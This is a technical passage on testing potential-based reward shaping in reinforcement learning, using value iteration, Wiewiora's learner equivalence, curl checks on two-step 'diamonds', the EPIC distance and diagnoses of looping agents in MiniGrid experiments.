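The tests so far check the reward. To check how it affects the task, one can solve a small environment with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The tester first freezes any running normaliser, since its output depends on earlier inputs, then puts the environment into each state, takes each action with all wrappers in place, and records the reward. Recomputing the rewards from the formula instead would miss errors in the environment's code.

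Solving the task once with r and once with the recorded rewards gives two tables of Q-values. Exact shaping predicts Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in every entry. In room D, with the exit worth 10 and γ left out of the shaping code:

| Action in D | Q − Φ, as exact shaping predicts | Q′ with γ omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Stay one step | 6.90 | 6.93 |
| Do a lap | 6.61 | 6.66 |

Leaving is still best, so a tester who compares only the policies would find nothing wrong. Comparing the values reveals the bug.

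Faulty shaping can leave the best policy of a single task unchanged, so passing the test with one potential is little evidence that the shaping term will work with another. The tester should repeat the comparison with random potentials of both signs, some with magnitudes well beyond any clipping limit and several times the best return.

Value iteration has to run long enough for this test to work. When the largest change in a round is ε, the values can still be off by as much as γε/(1 − γ), or 99ε at γ = 0.99. Stopping at a change of 0.0003 could therefore leave an error of about 0.03, as large as the one the test is meant to find.

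When transitions are random, Q-values can match even if the shaping term is wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe a transformation called S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average the same. If an action leads to B or C with equal probability, and the code adds 1 to the reward for reaching B and subtracts 1 from the reward for reaching C, every Q-value stays the same, but the straight-line fit would show the error.

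### Two learners with the same experience

Wiewiora's equivalence, proved in 2003, provides a test of the shaping code and the learning code together. One Q-learner receives the task reward plus shaping rewards and starts from an initial table Q_0(s, a). A second receives only the task reward and starts from Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s). If both process the same sequence of experiences with the same learning rate, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

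The proof is by induction. Before the first update, the second learner's table is higher than the first's by Φ(s) at every state s. As long as that holds, the second learner's estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its error, and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The sum, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the shaping term that the first learner receives as reward. The two errors are therefore equal, so both estimates change by the same amount and the difference remains Φ(s).

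Take the move from C to D, with potentials 2 and 3, all of the first learner's guesses at zero, γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1:

```
with shaping:      0 + 0.1 × (0.97 + 0.99 × 0 − 0)   =  0.097
without shaping:   2 + 0.1 × (0    + 0.99 × 3 − 2)   =  2.097
```

The guesses still differ by 2, the potential of C. If the code had omitted γ, the first line would give 0.100 and the difference would be 1.997. Using a discount g in the shaping term instead of γ shifts an update by the learning rate times (g − γ)Φ(s′), so the first update at which the difference changes shows where the fault entered. Clipping and a nonzero terminal potential show up in the same way, the latter because the second learner adds nothing for the state after the end.

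Wiewiora also proves that the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy (usually greedy, occasionally random) and softmax policies all meet this condition. With matched random seeds, the two training runs should therefore match from start to finish.

Even when the code is correct, rounding can break a tie differently in the two runs, which then produce different experiences and drift apart. It is safer to record one sequence of experiences and feed it to both learners, which is all the first theorem requires.

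The proof covers tables of Q-values, and Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, including versions with eligibility traces, which spread each update over recently visited states. A neural network is harder to initialize to exactly Q_0 + Φ, so one can instead add Φ as a fixed offset to the output of the second network and of its target network, if it has one. Both networks then start from the same weights and have the same errors and updates.

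PPO has no Q-values to initialise, but a similar test needs only one batch of experience. For any critic V, the advantages computed from the original reward r with V should match those computed from the received rewards with V − Φ. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, this requires zero potential at terminal states, correct treatment of time limits and an unnormalised reward. If the potential stays at K, omitting γ from the shaping term raises the advantages by up to about 0.17K with their settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

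For tasks with few enough states for a table, Wiewiora advises initialising the Q-values with the potential instead of using a shaping reward, which avoids errors in the shaping term.

### Checking a reward without knowing its potential

A tester may have the shaping reward but not the potential, for example because somebody else wrote the code. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) provides a test for this case. The paper treats γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a discounted version of a gradient. Just as the work done against gravity depends only on where a path begins and ends, the discounted sum of exact shaping rewards depends only on the first and last states and the number of steps.

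So any two routes of two steps with the same start and the same end must earn the same. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair a diamond, and the difference between the two discounted sums the curl. If the routes pass through states x and y, a shaping term with discount g has a curl of

(g − γ)(Φ(x) − Φ(y)),

which is zero for every potential only if g = γ.

Room D has a convenient diamond. The robot can wait one step and then move to A, or move to A and then wait there:

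| Shaping reward | Wait, then move | Move, then wait | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, γ = 0.99 | −0.03 − 0.99 × 3 = −3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| γ omitted | 0 − 0.99 × 3 = −2.97 | −3.00 | 0.03 |
| g = 0.99, learner at 0.995 | −0.03 − 0.995 × 3 = −3.015 | −3.00 | −0.015 |
| Clipped to [−1, 1] | −0.03 − 0.99 × 1 = −1.02 | −1.00 | −0.02 |

The first and third rows contain the same shaping rewards. They pass with one learner and fail with the other.

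A nonzero curl always means that the reward isn't exact shaping for that γ. For the converse, Jenner and colleagues require that any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. The four rooms don't satisfy this, since a robot that has left through the exit can't meet one that has gone to A. But it is also enough if the agent can stand still in every state. Setting the two routes of the diamond equal then gives

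```
F(s,s) + γF(s,s′)  =  F(s,s′) + γF(s′,s′)

F(s,s′)  =  γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),   where  Φ(s) = −F(s,s)/(1 − γ)
```

so the reward for standing still reveals the potential. In D it is −0.03, and 0.03/0.01 = 3. (A terminal state counts as one in which the agent stands still for ever at no reward.)

This test also works on reward code written by language models. Wang and colleagues remark that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. Suppose the bonus is 1 and γ is 0.99. Collecting the bonus and then waiting earns 1, while waiting and then collecting it earns 0.99, so the curl is 0.01. The bonus is a shaping term that omits γ, with a potential of 0 before the milestone and 1 after it.

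If the agent can't stay in the same state, one can search for the potential. Jenner and colleagues find the shaping term that, when subtracted from a reward, leaves the smallest weighted sum of squares over the possible transitions. If the reward is itself an exact shaping term for γ, the remainder is zero.

### EPIC

An older method puts a number on the difference between two reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which is zero for rewards that differ only by exact shaping and a positive factor. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

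```
C(R)(s,a,s′)  =  R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]
```

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises −R(s, A, S′) by 1, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way through the term with γ. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2).

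The γ in this formula has to be the learner's. If the shaping code uses g, the standard form of the shaped reward differs from that of the task reward by

(g − γ)(Φ(s′) − average Φ).

This is the leftover reward again, now centred on zero. EPIC therefore recognises the error in principle.

In practice the leftover may be too small to notice. If it is unrelated to the task reward and varies one hundredth as much, the distance is about 0.005. Gleave and colleagues ran a quick version of their estimate that made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals up to 0.023 wide. The full version took almost two hours, and its widest interval was 0.0056. A distance of 0.005 is easy to miss with either version. Yet the leftover adds up over about 100 steps at γ = 0.99, and at a distance of 0.005 their guarantee allows a loss in return of at least eight times the typical size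 of a reward. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, where soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the task.

γ is easy to omit, as one example in the 2020 paper shows. An agent on a line has to reach the origin, and the shaped reward is the sparse reward plus |x′| − |x|, where x is the agent's position. Gleave and colleagues used γ = 0.99 throughout and reported that EPIC correctly found this reward equivalent to the sparse one, with a distance below 0.001. By their definition, the two rewards as printed aren't equivalent, though the code may have included the missing γ.

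EPIC also needs rewards for transitions that can't happen, because it pairs states at random. A tester can call a reward function on such pairs but can't record what a learner would receive for them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400. They warn that the missing transitions distort the averages in EPIC's standard form. For a shaping bug, the straight-line fit or the diamonds will usually give a clearer answer with less work.

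### What training runs can show

It is still useful to record behaviour, since it may reveal a problem when nobody has thought to test the reward. The log should record the task return, the discounted shaping return and the episode length separately. With exact shaping, the discounted shaping return equals −Φ(s_0) in every episode that reaches a terminal state, throughout training. If the shaping return plus Φ(s_0) rises during training, the agent has found shaping reward that should have cancelled.

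Episode length helps detect an agent that delays but still finishes before the deadline, because its success rate looks normal. But loops and detours alone are not evidence of a bug. On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents returned to a state they had already visited on 9.3% of steps with the shortest-path potential and 29.9% with straight-line distance, although both used the exact shaping formula.

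An agent that behaves strangely may have a bad objective or may have learned badly. To find out which, a tester can run the agent and a simple hand-written policy that completes the task from the same starting states, then compute the discounted sum of received rewards for each. If loitering scores higher than finishing on the received reward but not on the task reward, the received reward is causing the problem. Exact shaping can't reverse the order of two policies, except through the potential left over at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that in the 324-step episodes, this leftover potential changes the difference between any two policies' scores by at most about 0.08 for potentials between −1 and 0, and that the result also holds for policies that see only part of the grid. If finishing scores higher on the received reward but the agent still loiters, the agent has learned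 badly.

Another test is to scale the potential. Multiplying Φ by 2, 4 or 8 does not change the best policy under exact shaping, but if the shaping is broken, it multiplies the leftover reward while the task reward stays the same. In the four rooms with γ omitted, the robot should leave until the factor passes 10/3. Beyond that, the potential of D exceeds the value of the exit, and the robot should wait forever. A sudden change like this is good evidence of a broken shaping term, but a gradual loss of performance is not, because exact shaping with large potentials can also slow learning, and a normaliser around the sum will shrink the task reward as the potentials grow.

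### The loops that shaping seemed to explain

An agent's behaviour can convincingly suggest that the shaping term is broken when it isn't. In the MiniGrid experiments with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten runs with exact shaping failed (seeds 4, 5 and 8). In those three runs, almost every training episode timed out, and the final policy looped in every test episode when it always took its highest-rated action.

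The agents were doing badly on the discounted return they were trained to maximize. Standing at the start for the whole episode earns a discounted return of about 0.96, while reaching the goal in 20 steps earns about 1.78, including the task reward. The per-step bonus that comes with negative potentials had seemed to be the cause because timeouts collected more undiscounted reward than successes in the log.

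Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by rerunning the same ten seeds with the shifted potential, which turns the bonus into a penalty. In the runs that learned, timeouts now received between −0.61 and −0.85 in undiscounted shaping reward and successes between −0.10 and −0.16, so successes scored higher even in the undiscounted log. Two runs still failed. Seed 4 failed again, and seed 6 failed after having learned with the original potential. Seeds 5 and 8, which had failed before, now learned.

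They conclude that the per-step term alone doesn't explain the loops, though it could still have contributed. Even if the shift had prevented every failure, the drop from three failures in ten runs to none would have had a two-sided p-value of 0.21 in Fisher's exact test. They chose this experiment after seeing the failures and call it exploratory.

After 500,000 steps with the shift, five of the ten runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5 per cent of training episodes, compared with three without it. Someone who had read the log, blamed the shaping formula and "repaired" it would have slowed some runs without stopping the loops, and might have been tempted to drop γ next.

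Besides runs without the reward normaliser, an experiment that gives the critic the shortest-path distance directly would help narrow down the causes, because the critic would no longer have to infer the potential from a 5 × 5 view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention that their study didn't do this.
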